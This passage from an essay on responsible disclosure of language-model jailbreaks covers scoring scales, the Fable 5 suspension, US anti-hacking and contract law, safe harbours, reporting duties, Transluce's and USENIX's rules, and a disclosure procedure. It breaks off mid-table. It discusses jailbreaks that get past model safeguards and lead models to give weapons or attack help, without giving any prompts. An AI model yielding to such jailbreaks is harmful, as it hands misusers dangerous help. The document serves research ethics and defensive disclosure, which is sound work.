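The last column covers a different kind of publicity, where the help itself is available elsewhere and the score falls to zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else could would have scored highly, but one that did the same today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June was also that the help was available elsewhere. "It was already public" can therefore mean that attackers have the method, which raises the score, or that they have no use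 for it, which lowers the score.

### What the scores leave out

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the finding produced no capability gain and belongs in CJS-0. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the rule that scoring stops when capability gain is zero is essentially the argument it had made to the government. That doesn't make the rule wrong. Resilient Cyber worries more generally that a scale developers maintain for their own models will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, and it would prefer an existing security organisation to take over the work. The FMF framework doesn't remove this concern, because the FMF's members are developers too. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the framework.

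A shared scale would not have settled the June dispute either. The two sides could have agreed on every rule and still disagreed about the capability gain, because the gain depends on what the jailbreak would do on harder targets. CAISI could perhaps have tested this before the government acted, as it later tested the repair.

On Anthropic's scale, a trusted reporter's silence is enough to bring a jailbreak's discoverability score down to zero, so a researcher can raise the score of her own finding by publishing it. A very simple jailbreak that she keeps confidential seems to fit both ends of the scale, because she hasn't told anyone but someone else could find it in an afternoon. How easily others could find it ought to count for more, because her silence doesn't stop them from looking.

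Both scales also leave out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so neither can rate a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, the kind of jailbreak developers pay the most for.

### A jailbreak nobody has seen

In July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but declined to release it, citing fear that models would be banned. This claim is separate from Pliny's June claim and from Amazon's finding. As far as is publicly known, Pliny has still not released the jailbreak and nobody has independently verified it.

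FAR.AI's failure to find such a jailbreak for Fable 5 that month doesn't settle whether one exists, because someone with unusual skill might find what those tests missed. But claiming to have one is easy, since a person with no working jailbreak could give the same explanation for not showing one.

Even so, the stated fear was reasonable. The government had just withdrawn a model over a finding that its developer called narrow, so somebody with a universal one could expect at least as strong a reaction. Most researchers want developers to fix the weaknesses they find, and few want all users, possibly including themselves, to lose the product.

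### Severe findings and drastic reactions

If a jailbreak unlocks something severe, a researcher should tell the developer privately and quickly, even if she found it in ten minutes and it seems too trivial to report. Being easy to find makes it more dangerous, because a novice can use it and other people will probably find it soon. A long embargo would make less sense.

The Amazon finding supports this only in part, because it seems to have been simple but probably wasn't severe. It does show that a developer can act on a report quickly. Anthropic had a classifier for the specific technique within 18 days, and might have built one without any suspension if somebody had sent it the full report at the start. This suggests that private notice can be useful even if nobody can fix jailbreaks in general.

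The Fable 5 case also gives people reasons to keep quiet. A researcher who reports a finding can't control who else hears about it, and a developer may have to pass a severe report on to officials. Developers have reasons to be wary too. According to Techzine, OpenAI held back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models, "seemingly spooked" by the affair. A company that fears losing its product over one narrow jailbreak might look less hard for others, or avoid writing down what it finds. If a report to the government can take a model off the market, a competitor has an incentive to send its findings there instead of to the developer.

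There is little evidence that this has deterred anyone, and most of it is Pliny's explanation for withholding a universal jailbreak that may not exist. Pliny's stated fear is also a better reason for not publishing a jailbreak than for not reporting it to Anthropic, which had by then opened a programme that takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone. If Pliny had a universal jailbreak and reported it there, Anthropic could fix the weakness without making it public. If Pliny told no one, the weakness may still be there for someone else to find.

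Governments could make such reports less frightening without giving up the power to act on them. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In June it received a letter that, by its account, didn't explain the problem. Whatever officials decide about a model, they have the same reason as any other finder to give the developer full details, because its engineers can't block a jailbreak they haven't seen.

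## Whether querying a public interface is authorised

So far the researcher's defence has been that she did not break into anything and did only what any customer can do. A lawyer would ask whether she was allowed to run the queries, whether she may publish the results, and whether any law obliges her to report them. The answers can differ, since she might break a contract by testing a model and still be free to publish what she found.

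Much of the relevant law is American, because most of the largest developers are.

### The anti-hacking law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The law covers essentially every computer connected to the internet. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, and anyone who suffers damage or loss can sue.

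For years, courts disagreed about whether people with valid accounts exceeded their authorised access by breaking the owner's rules. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that testing a service in breach of its terms might count as exceeding authorised access. On that reading, a company could make an experiment a crime by prohibiting it in its terms of service.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the view that people violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using access they already have for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000. He used his own login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. The court decided by six votes to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled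 to use the database. A person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them.

The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". They worried that the government's broader reading would criminalise millions of people who break the terms of ordinary websites, for example by using a pseudonym. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but takes it for a joyride. A developer might feel the same way about someone who buys access to a chatbot and uses it to get help with weapons, but the majority didn't think this law covered the misuse of permitted access.

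In a footnote to Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorised or whether a contract can too. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, expects contracts to matter mainly for insiders, such as employees and parties to commercial deals, and thinks outsiders will probably be liable only if they bypass a technical barrier. A researcher with a paid API account is somewhere in between, because she isn't an employee but has accepted a contract.

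### Whether a refusal is a closed gate

Her account lets her into the service. Anyone calling her a hacker would have to argue that the safeguard is a gate and that the model's harmful help is an area behind it. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. He uses the term broadly, to include prompts users write to get past content restrictions. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, also examine types of prompt injection separately. This seems sensible, since an attack that exposes a stranger's email is much closer to ordinary hacking than one that produces a rude poem.

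Henderson and Lemley (2024) give the most detailed reply in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They consider it "a stretch" to call jailbreaking hacking. The user has asked questions that the model answered against its creator's wishes, but she hasn't stolen a password or got past a code restriction.

Their argument seems stronger, at least for safeguards that consist of training a model to refuse. The model generated the harmful reply when she asked for it, rather than retrieving it from a stored file. It used the same parameters it uses for everything else, and it may answer one wording of a question and refuse another, so it is hard to say what the off-limits area would be.

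A separate filter looks more like a gate than the model's own refusals do, because it is distinct software between the customer and the reply. But a filter usually checks what a reply contains and doesn't control which stored data a customer may open. The distinction would also be awkward to apply, since the researcher usually can't tell whether she has got past a filter or the model's own refusals.

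In December 2024 Microsoft brought the best-known lawsuit over bypassed safeguards. It accused a group of using stolen customer keys to get harmful images from its Azure OpenAI service, and its claims included one under the CFAA. Using a stolen key is unauthorised access on any reading, so the case offers little guidance on a customer who uses her own.

The CFAA also covers damage, which it defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The Supreme Court read "damage" and "loss" as concerned with technological harms such as corrupted files, and a jailbroken model works as before for other customers. Someone could still argue that a jailbreak impairs the model's integrity, as they could under the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. A developer would have a stronger claim if the researcher sent so many automated requests that the service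 slowed down for other people.

### What prosecutors have promised

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of its manual last updated in May 2022, further limits federal prosecutors. They may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service available to the general public, including one with paid registration that needs no human approval. An ordinary API account fits this description almost exactly.

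The department also won't bring such a case unless code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant entered an area from which she was unconditionally barred. A model that discusses explosives with a chemistry student but refuses to help a bomber build a bomb doesn't fit that description well.

However, if a company expressly revokes someone's permission, for instance in a clear written demand to stop that she receives and understands, the department will treat her as unauthorised from then on. Opening a second account after such a demand is therefore much riskier than breaking the terms in the first place. An automated suspension notice may or may not be clear enough to count as revocation.

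Prosecutors should also decline to charge good-faith security research. The Department of Justice defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must use what she learns primarily to make that class of product or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a company isn't acting in good faith.

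This protection depends partly on whether a jailbreak is a security flaw, which people who define vulnerabilities haven't settled. If it is, someone who tests for one carefully should qualify. If it is only a behavioural flaw, she may not, though the rule about terms of service would still protect her. The definition doesn't require her to tell the developer what she found, but if she published working prompts for making a pathogen, she would have trouble showing that she had tried to avoid harm.

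The policy offers limited protection because it guides prosecutors and gives defendants no right they could enforce in court. The digital rights group EFF points out in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy does nothing about civil suits or state anti-hacking laws, some of which are even broader than the CFAA. A developer that disagreed with the department could still sue, and the researcher would have to pay a lawyer even if she won.

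### Copyright and fraud

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Models can memorise copyrighted text, and developers train them not to repeat it. A developer might therefore claim that its safeguards protect copyrighted works and that a jailbreak unlawfully circumvents them.

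In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from section 1201 for AI research, which the Justice Department and some researchers had requested. According to Henderson and Lemley, the office reasoned that getting past a model's guardrails isn't circumvention under that section, so researchers didn't need an exemption. The refusal was therefore mostly good news for researchers, although a judge could still disagree with the office. Henderson and Lemley think a developer would be unwise to bring a section 1201 claim, because it would have to argue that its model stores copyrighted works, which is what authors suing AI companies allege.

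An exemption would have lifted the ban in section 1201, but every developer could still have closed a researcher's account.

Fraud law is less settled. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that people who probe a model's guardrails may give it false information. Fraud usually involves deceiving somebody to get money or property, and lying to a chatbot fits that description less easily. A researcher who gave the company false information, such as an invented employer on an application for restricted access, would face more legal risk than one who lied only to the chatbot.

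### The terms she accepted

The researcher's legal position is much weaker under her contract with the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful replies violates developers' usage policies. The table gives the rules of four developers, and each entry is dated because companies often revise these terms.

| Terms | What they forbid | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, terms of use, December 2024 | Bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations | None in the terms themselves |
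| Anthropic, usage policy, September 2025 | Intentionally bypassing guardrails to get harmful output, including by jailbreaking | Prior authorisation from Anthropic |
| Google, terms of service, May 2024 | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection | Google's own safety and bug testing programmes |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 licence, September 2024 | Intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures | None for good-faith research |

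Meta's licence covers a model that people download, and the other three cover services. Anthropic and Google make exceptions only for testing that they have approved or organised. Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, which narrows its exception. It's unclear whether reporting a jailbreak through the product's feedback button counts as taking part in a testing programme.

A publicly accessible interface can still prohibit some queries, just as a swimming pool that sells tickets to everyone can forbid diving. The researcher is right that any customer was able to see the model fail, but most of those who tried would have broken the same terms she did. Her point still has some force as a claim about danger, since a usage policy won't deter people who want help with a weapon.

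Breaking these terms may have few legal consequences. Henderson and Lemley report that, by late 2024, no model creator had sought damages or an injunction in court to enforce its terms. They doubt that many of the terms are enforceable. US copyright law overrides some contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright, and developers probably have no copyright in their models' output. Courts disagree about how broadly copyright law overrides such claims. Those that follow the 1996 decision *ProCD* tend to enforce the contracts, while the federal appeals court in New York has been more willing to reject the claims.

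Henderson and Lemley expect terms that stop customers from building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, because they come closest to controlling copying. Specific rules against harmful use have a better chance. A ban on bypassing safeguards has little to do with copying, so it is probably among the more enforceable terms. But the developer would still need to show what it lost from the breach, and that loss is hard to calculate for 200 test requests that the customer paid for.

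A developer can close an account without going to court. Researchers are more likely to face this penalty than any other, and it can be serious for those whose work depends on comparing each new version of a model with the last. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* reports that people studying generative AI have begun to receive threats like those made against social media researchers, which included threats to suspend their accounts. Henderson and Lemley argue that restrictive terms of use may discourage honest researchers without stopping malicious users. They also cite evidence that people tend to feel bound by a contract even when a court wouldn't enforce it.

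### Whether she may publish

Even if she broke the terms by running the tests, it doesn't follow that she can't publish the results. Developers generally claim no ownership of what their models produce, and some assign whatever rights exist to the user. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies generally don't restrict customers from sharing outputs. Copyright therefore gives a developer little basis for suppressing a paper that quotes its model. (A confidentiality agreement signed to join a bounty is another matter.)

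Publication has legal risks of its own. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists publishing code that others may misuse as a separate risk. The content of a model's reply can also matter more than how a researcher obtained it. US law makes it a crime to distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a federal crime of violence. A researcher publishing a safety paper presumably has no such intent, but the law is one more reason to print failure rates instead of transcripts. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to make or possess whatever her purpose, so she shouldn't test for it by trying to produce it.

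Anthropic asks for secrecy until it replies in writing, as a condition of its promise not to sue. Someone who ignores this condition gives up the promise, but the condition does not itself make publishing illegal.

### Safe harbours and who stands behind them

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Ordinary security researchers have had such promises for years, but the promises often leave out model behaviour, as Anthropic's disclosure policy does. Anthropic also decides who acted in good faith, and its promise not to sue doesn't mention account suspensions. Someone who reports a jailbreak to the address Anthropic provides is doing what the company asked. If it then sued her, she would have a good moral argument, but it is less clear whether she would have a legal one.

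*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers commit to protecting people who do good-faith safety research and follow the company's disclosure rules. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue these researchers, and under a technical one, they would also protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. According to Albert and colleagues, one of the paper's main concerns was uncertainty about how laws like the CFAA apply to services such as ChatGPT.

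The technical part is harder to provide, because a monitoring system receives the same requests from an honest tester and a dangerous customer. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers could let trusted outsiders, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or could give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal. Vetting would make wrongful suspensions less likely, but it would also favour people with university posts over someone like Owiredu-Ashley, who worked alone. Any researcher could appeal, but only after losing access to their account.

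In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard form of such a promise, the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research on its systems as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. This directly addresses the contract problem, but only for companies that adopt it and systems they own or control. A researcher who tests the same technique on three companies' models needs to check whether each company has adopted it.

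The nearest thing to an official safe harbour is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give outside evaluators access to their riskiest models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is close to CERT/CC's 45 calendar days.

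The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The code also may not protect someone who simply buys an account, because the promise is part of a commitment to provide access to independent external evaluators. Companies are to publish criteria for selecting these evaluators, so a company could argue that the promise covers only the people it has accepted. A researcher could complain to the Commission's AI Office, but she isn't a party to the code and probably couldn't enforce it herself.

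| Promise | Who is bound | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors, as internal guidance | Civil suits, state laws, account bans |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Anthropic | Adversarial testing of models |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Nobody, until a developer adopts it | Everything, until then |
| HackerOne's terms | Companies that adopt them | Other companies' models |
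| EU code of practice | Companies that sign the safety chapter | Meta, and perhaps uninvited testers |

A developer's promise to protect a researcher doesn't bind anyone else. A prosecutor can still bring charges, and if she tests the model through another firm's product, that firm's own terms apply.

### Whether the law makes anyone report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with an early warning within 24 hours. These duties apply from 11 September 2026. They fall on manufacturers, although the Act is the law most likely to give the impression that researchers must report what they find.

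They may not cover a jailbreak. The Act covers software that a company places on the market and any remote processing the software needs to work. A chat app on a phone, with the model behind it, could qualify, but an API or website sold purely as a service generally wouldn't. The Act's definition of a vulnerability gives more support for coverage, because it refers to weaknesses that a "cyber threat" can exploit, and EU law defines such threats to include events that could harm people other than a system's users. Those people could arguably include the victims of a weapon that a chatbot helped to build, though legislators were probably thinking of attacks on computers.

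Even if a jailbreak is a vulnerability under the Act, the researcher's own tests wouldn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. A vulnerability is actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and she isn't malicious. Under the Act, the duty to report also falls on the manufacturer, though the researcher may report voluntarily.

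Her position could change if she worked for a company that builds products on someone else's model. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains it. If a model counts as a component and a jailbreak as a vulnerability, which are both open questions, her employer would have to report the jailbreak to the model's developer.

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These are events that lead to real harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a measured failure rate doesn't count. This duty doesn't fall on outside researchers either.

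China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, go further. Suppliers must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules encourage individuals to notify the supplier but don't require it. Anyone who wants to publish a vulnerability must normally wait until the supplier has provided a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must first consult the supplier and report to the authorities. They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made for exploiting the flaw.

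The rules cover security vulnerabilities in hardware and software but don't specify whether a model's behaviour can be one. If Chinese officials decided that it can, a researcher waiting for a fix could wait indefinitely, because nobody has a general fix for jailbreaks. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. Under that interpretation, a researcher in Shanghai who found a jailbreak in an American model could report it to the developer but couldn't lawfully report it to CERT/CC, even if the developer never answered.

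## What a researcher owes, to whom and when

The law mostly lets researchers decide whether to report a jailbreak, so their obligations come largely from ethics and professional custom. They might have as many as six obligations, though the case for some is much stronger than for others.

### Six candidate duties

A researcher's strongest obligation is probably to notify the developer. If the model runs as a closed service, only the developer can change its safeguards, and sending an email takes little effort. USENIX, which runs one of the main academic conferences on computer security, adds in the ethics guidelines for its 2026 symposium that hostile people may discover the same weakness independently, so a researcher who stays silent leaves others exposed.

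If the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, she has the same reason to write to those companies. It's less clear what she owes companies whose models she hasn't tried. Testing them costs money and probably breaks another contract, but she can write that the technique worked on one model and may work on theirs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share such information. She could ask the first developer to pass her report on, but she couldn't check that it had, and companies outside the forum might never hear about it.

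A researcher owes restraint to the people a reader could hurt using what she publishes. Canada's industry department, ISED, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to withhold sensitive details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the evaluation. Nobody has settled how much to withhold. Reporting on a discussion of evaluations, UK AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and keeping others from reproducing dangerous capabilities, without resolving it.

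Restraint can apply to testing as well. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic expects researchers under its disclosure policy to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. With the mail server, reading one message from a test account would be enough. With a model, this limit conflicts with the duty to be accurate. One success proves that a safeguard can fail, but supporting a claim about erosion may take hundreds of attempts. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether Anthropic would hold her to the limit.

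Accuracy matters because most readers can't repeat a researcher's tests and have to trust her account of them. ISED asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. She should also disclose her competing interests. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. By that standard, someone who consulted for an AI company three years ago should say so in a paper about how badly a rival's safeguards failed.

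Her duty to publish is less obvious. Users can't avoid a weakness they haven't heard of, and a developer may ignore private reports if it doesn't expect the findings to be published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think policymakers, users and the wider public should learn that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to tell them. But a hobbyist who sends a careful report and never publishes hasn't obviously wronged anybody, and USENIX reminds authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. The duty seems strongest when people could use her evidence to protect themselves and the developer won't tell them.

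Another possible reason for a researcher to leave some working inputs out of her report is to test the fix later, since a developer may announce a fix that blocks only the inputs she reported. Suppose she holds back 20 inputs that worked, and none of them works after the fix. At 95% confidence, as many as 14% of similar inputs could still work. She should also run each held-back input several times before she notifies the developer. An input that worked once by luck will probably fail later even without a fix, and she would then wrongly conclude that the developer had fixed the weakness.

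### Transluce's rules

Transluce has turned several of these duties into rules. It generally discloses novel security vulnerabilities to both the developer and the public, telling the developer first, particularly where there is evidence that this will reduce harm. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally won't delay publication more than 60 days after notifying the developer. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

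The 60 days are a maximum, so Transluce could publish after a week without breaking its own policy. It sets no limit for systems that aren't publicly available, presumably because the public isn't yet using them.

If Transluce reasonably believes that a security vulnerability could transfer to other AI systems, it may also tell their developers and the companies that host the affected systems, but it doesn't commit to doing so. This policy is weaker than one might expect, since jailbreaks often transfer and universal jailbreaks are among the few safeguard failures Transluce treats as security vulnerabilities.

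For behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose at all and whether to give advance notice. It considers these questions, among others:

- Does a reasonable, specific fix exist, and is it feasible, or is the flaw an unsolved scientific problem?
- Is the developer likely to fix the flaw before a reasonable notice period runs out?
- Would keeping the flaw private during that period make the public safer, or would people be better off knowing so that they could choose a safer product?

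A researcher can have reasons both to notify the developer before publishing and to publish immediately. For example, a developer might be able to make its chatbot less flattering within a month, which favours notifying it first, but users would still benefit from hearing about the flattery today.

The policy has a gap for the researcher's kind of finding because Transluce's commitment covers *novel* security vulnerabilities without defining "novel". Transluce's scheme counts a universal jailbreak made entirely from published techniques as a security vulnerability, but someone could argue that it isn't novel and that Transluce needn't report it. "Novel" could also mean that nobody has reported the failure on this model. This reading fits the policy better, because Transluce says it wants developers to know about serious flaws before the public does.

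Transluce also allows itself five exceptions.

| Reason for the exception | What Transluce may do |
|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the system, or give them only to developers |
| Integrity of the evaluation | Keep back some attack strings so that it can still measure the problem and verify a fix |
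| Uncooperative developers | Give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers |
| Binding agreements | Depart from the policy where an NDA or other terms of privileged access prevent it from complying, while trying to keep to the policy's spirit |
| Privacy | Redact sensitive personal information |

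The exception for uncooperative developers protects evaluators, who would otherwise have to identify themselves to a company that might sue them or close their accounts. It also gives companies a reason to offer better terms. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that companies adopting HackerOne's standard terms promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

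But the exception could cover many developers, because even companies with a safe harbour often exclude model behaviour from it. And the people a fix would protect did not write the company's legal policy. A researcher who distrusts a developer can ask CERT/CC to pass on her report, or send it anonymously. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that developers accept anonymous flaw reports from outside evaluators. The lack of a safe harbour is a good reason to be careful about how she gives notice, but a weaker reason not to notify the developer at all.

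### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. According to Transluce, evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in these evaluations (requirement 5.4).

On that description, even an evaluator who claims to have found nothing new needs a policy. The requirement doesn't appear to specify how long an embargo should last or whether known techniques call for notice, so an evaluator could apparently comply by promising notice only for novel vulnerabilities, as Transluce does. Transluce isn't an independent judge of whether its policy complies, because its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

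Bak-Coleman thinks the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes, although his complaint is about conflicts of interest, not disclosure. The employment question in its checklist covers only evaluation staff who simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who is waiting for a job offer. He also argues that the standard can't deal with the influence developers gain by controlling future access. That matters for disclosure because an evaluator who hopes to test the next model before its release has a reason to agree when the developer asks for another month of silence. A researcher with an ordinary account has less to lose, as long as she can keep the account.

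### What conferences require when nothing is new

Academic researchers also have to meet conferences' ethics standards. Security conferences became stricter about ethics after researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted vulnerable code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its developers' consent. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for instance, has had a research ethics committee since 2022 and encourages authors to read the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research.

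In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX expects researchers to disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they discover them, unless they have strong and convincing reasons to delay. Reviewers may reject a paper if its authors didn't disclose before submission and can't justify the delay. Authors must also state whom they told and the outcome. If a weakness is widespread, USENIX suggests that disclosing through a coordinator such as CISA may be the most ethical course.

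The guidelines contain no exception for known techniques. An author who delays telling the developer has to explain why the delay was in the interest of users or people in general. Prior publication of the techniques shows at most that a report might not help much. It doesn't show that users are better off if the developer hears later.

A researcher who submits a jailbreak paper to USENIX would find it awkward to argue that her finding is only behaviour and therefore not a vulnerability. The guidelines don't define "vulnerability", but USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks that security papers may study. She would have to tell reviewers that her jailbreak is enough of a security problem to publish there but doesn't need to be reported.

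Following precedent doesn't satisfy the guidelines either. USENIX asks whether it is enough to say that a procedure comes from past work, and answers "No!" Similar-looking cases can differ in ways that change the conclusion, and something that was ethical a few years ago may not be now. Earlier experiments on a live service don't automatically justify running similar ones again. An author who tests a commercial model should consider the cost to the provider and the effect on other customers, and try to make the experiment smaller. She must weigh the risks before breaking the terms of service, though she may leave the details out of the paper. USENIX also expects research teams to consider their own members, such as an assistant who has to read hundreds of disturbing replies.

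The rules for the 2027 symposium are looser. USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, though it strongly encourages one and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers still evaluate ethics and can reject a paper over it. USENIX expects work using established approaches to usually need little ethical analysis, and expects authors and reviewers to focus on cases with "new and/or substantive risk of harm". A researcher who repeats a known technique could therefore write a short statement if the results are harmless, but if the technique gets a model to give serious help with a weapon, the risk is substantive even though the approach is old.

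USENIX has also stopped inviting replication papers. It welcomed them in 2026, when they needed an ethics appendix like every other submission. Someone whose only result is that an old technique still works may now find it harder to publish there.

Giving a vendor notice need not delay a conference paper much. In USENIX's first round for 2027, authors had to submit by 25 August 2026 and were due to hear the decision 100 days later, on 3 December. A 60-day embargo that began on the day of submission would have ended well before the decision. Anonymous review doesn't prevent authors from giving notice, because USENIX lets them contact vendors while the paper is under review. The embargo causes more delay if a researcher planned to post the paper online at once, which USENIX also allows.

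### Who gains from early publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress. If she publishes now, parents can choose another product and a clinic can stop recommending this one. If she waits two months, more people will rely on it without knowing about the danger.

Publication can also push developers to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks with its closed one for biology, and they attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. But that pressure came from a government that had reportedly forced a product off the market, and few research papers can exert that much pressure.

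Early publication also helps people who want to misuse the model, for as long as the weakness lasts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the militant group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking, and they write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks. Such people may well read research on jailbreaking. But they may already know the published techniques, in which case the researcher's paper would mostly save them from having to find out which model to try.

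An embargo helps with misuse only to the extent that someone reduces the danger before it ends. If a fix takes $F$ days from the date of notice, and she publishes after $T$ days, misusers have both her paper and a working weakness for

$$\max(0, F - T)$$

days. The table compares publishing at once with waiting 60 days.

| Days until the fix | Days of exposure if she publishes at once | Days of exposure after a 60-day embargo |
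|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 30 |
| 600 | 600 | 540 |
| Never fixed | No end | No end |

If the fix takes 40 days, waiting prevents all of the misuse that her paper would have caused. If it takes 600, waiting prevents only a tenth of it, and users go uninformed for two months. If publicity would have made the developer work faster, the embargo may achieve even less. This assumes that every day is equally dangerous, which isn't quite right, but it shows why her estimate of the time to a fix matters more than the exact length of the embargo.

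Many problems with model behaviour belong in the lower half of the table. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says there is no patch to issue when AI agents use access they shouldn't have reached, because the failures are often behavioural and don't happen every time. Under the AI security company HiddenLayer's disclosure policy, if a fix isn't reasonably likely within the agreed time, the software's maintainer must post an advisory that lists possible mitigations. HiddenLayer may then share details so that others can protect themselves.

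Disclosure is harder still for open-weight models, because a developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded. An embargo that lasts until a new version is released doesn't protect companies still running the old one, and they learn of the weakness from publication at the same time as people who would misuse it.

For weaknesses in open-weight models, what a researcher publishes matters more than when she publishes it. A method for getting weapons instructions out of a downloaded model will be about as dangerous in 60 days as it is now, so she may have to withhold it permanently. Transluce mentions open-weight models in its exception for dangerous information for the same reason. The researcher can still publish the failure rate and the general kind of weakness immediately.

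### A short procedure

The researcher can work through the following steps before publishing.

1. Has the developer already published about the same failure rate, for the same technique on the same version? If so, she can cite that and skip the notice. Otherwise she notifies every developer whose model she has seen fail, however old the techniques are. If she doesn't trust a developer, she goes through a coordinator.
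2. What would the worst replies let someone do that he couldn't easily do already? If the answer is very little, she needs no embargo and can send the notice on the day she publishes. If she can't tell, she asks a specialist before publishing anything.
3. If the replies would give a misuser serious help, can anyone reduce the danger within about two months? If so, she sets a publication date up to 60 days away, or sooner if people are already exploiting the weakness. If not, she doesn't wait for a fix, but she leaves out whatever would help an attacker, permanently if necessary.
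4. Are people coming to harm who could protect themselves if they knew? If so, she publishes a general warning as soon as she has checked her results, even if she is holding back the details.
5. Just before she publishes the full results, she tests the model again and reports both sets of figures.

The 60-day period is Transluce's, and CERT/CC's 45 days would also be reasonable. Prior publication matters mainly at the third step, and the researcher still owes notice at the first.

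### Four cases

The findings in the table are invented, and the answers assume that no NDA binds the researcher.

| Finding | Whom she notifies | When she publishes | What she withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
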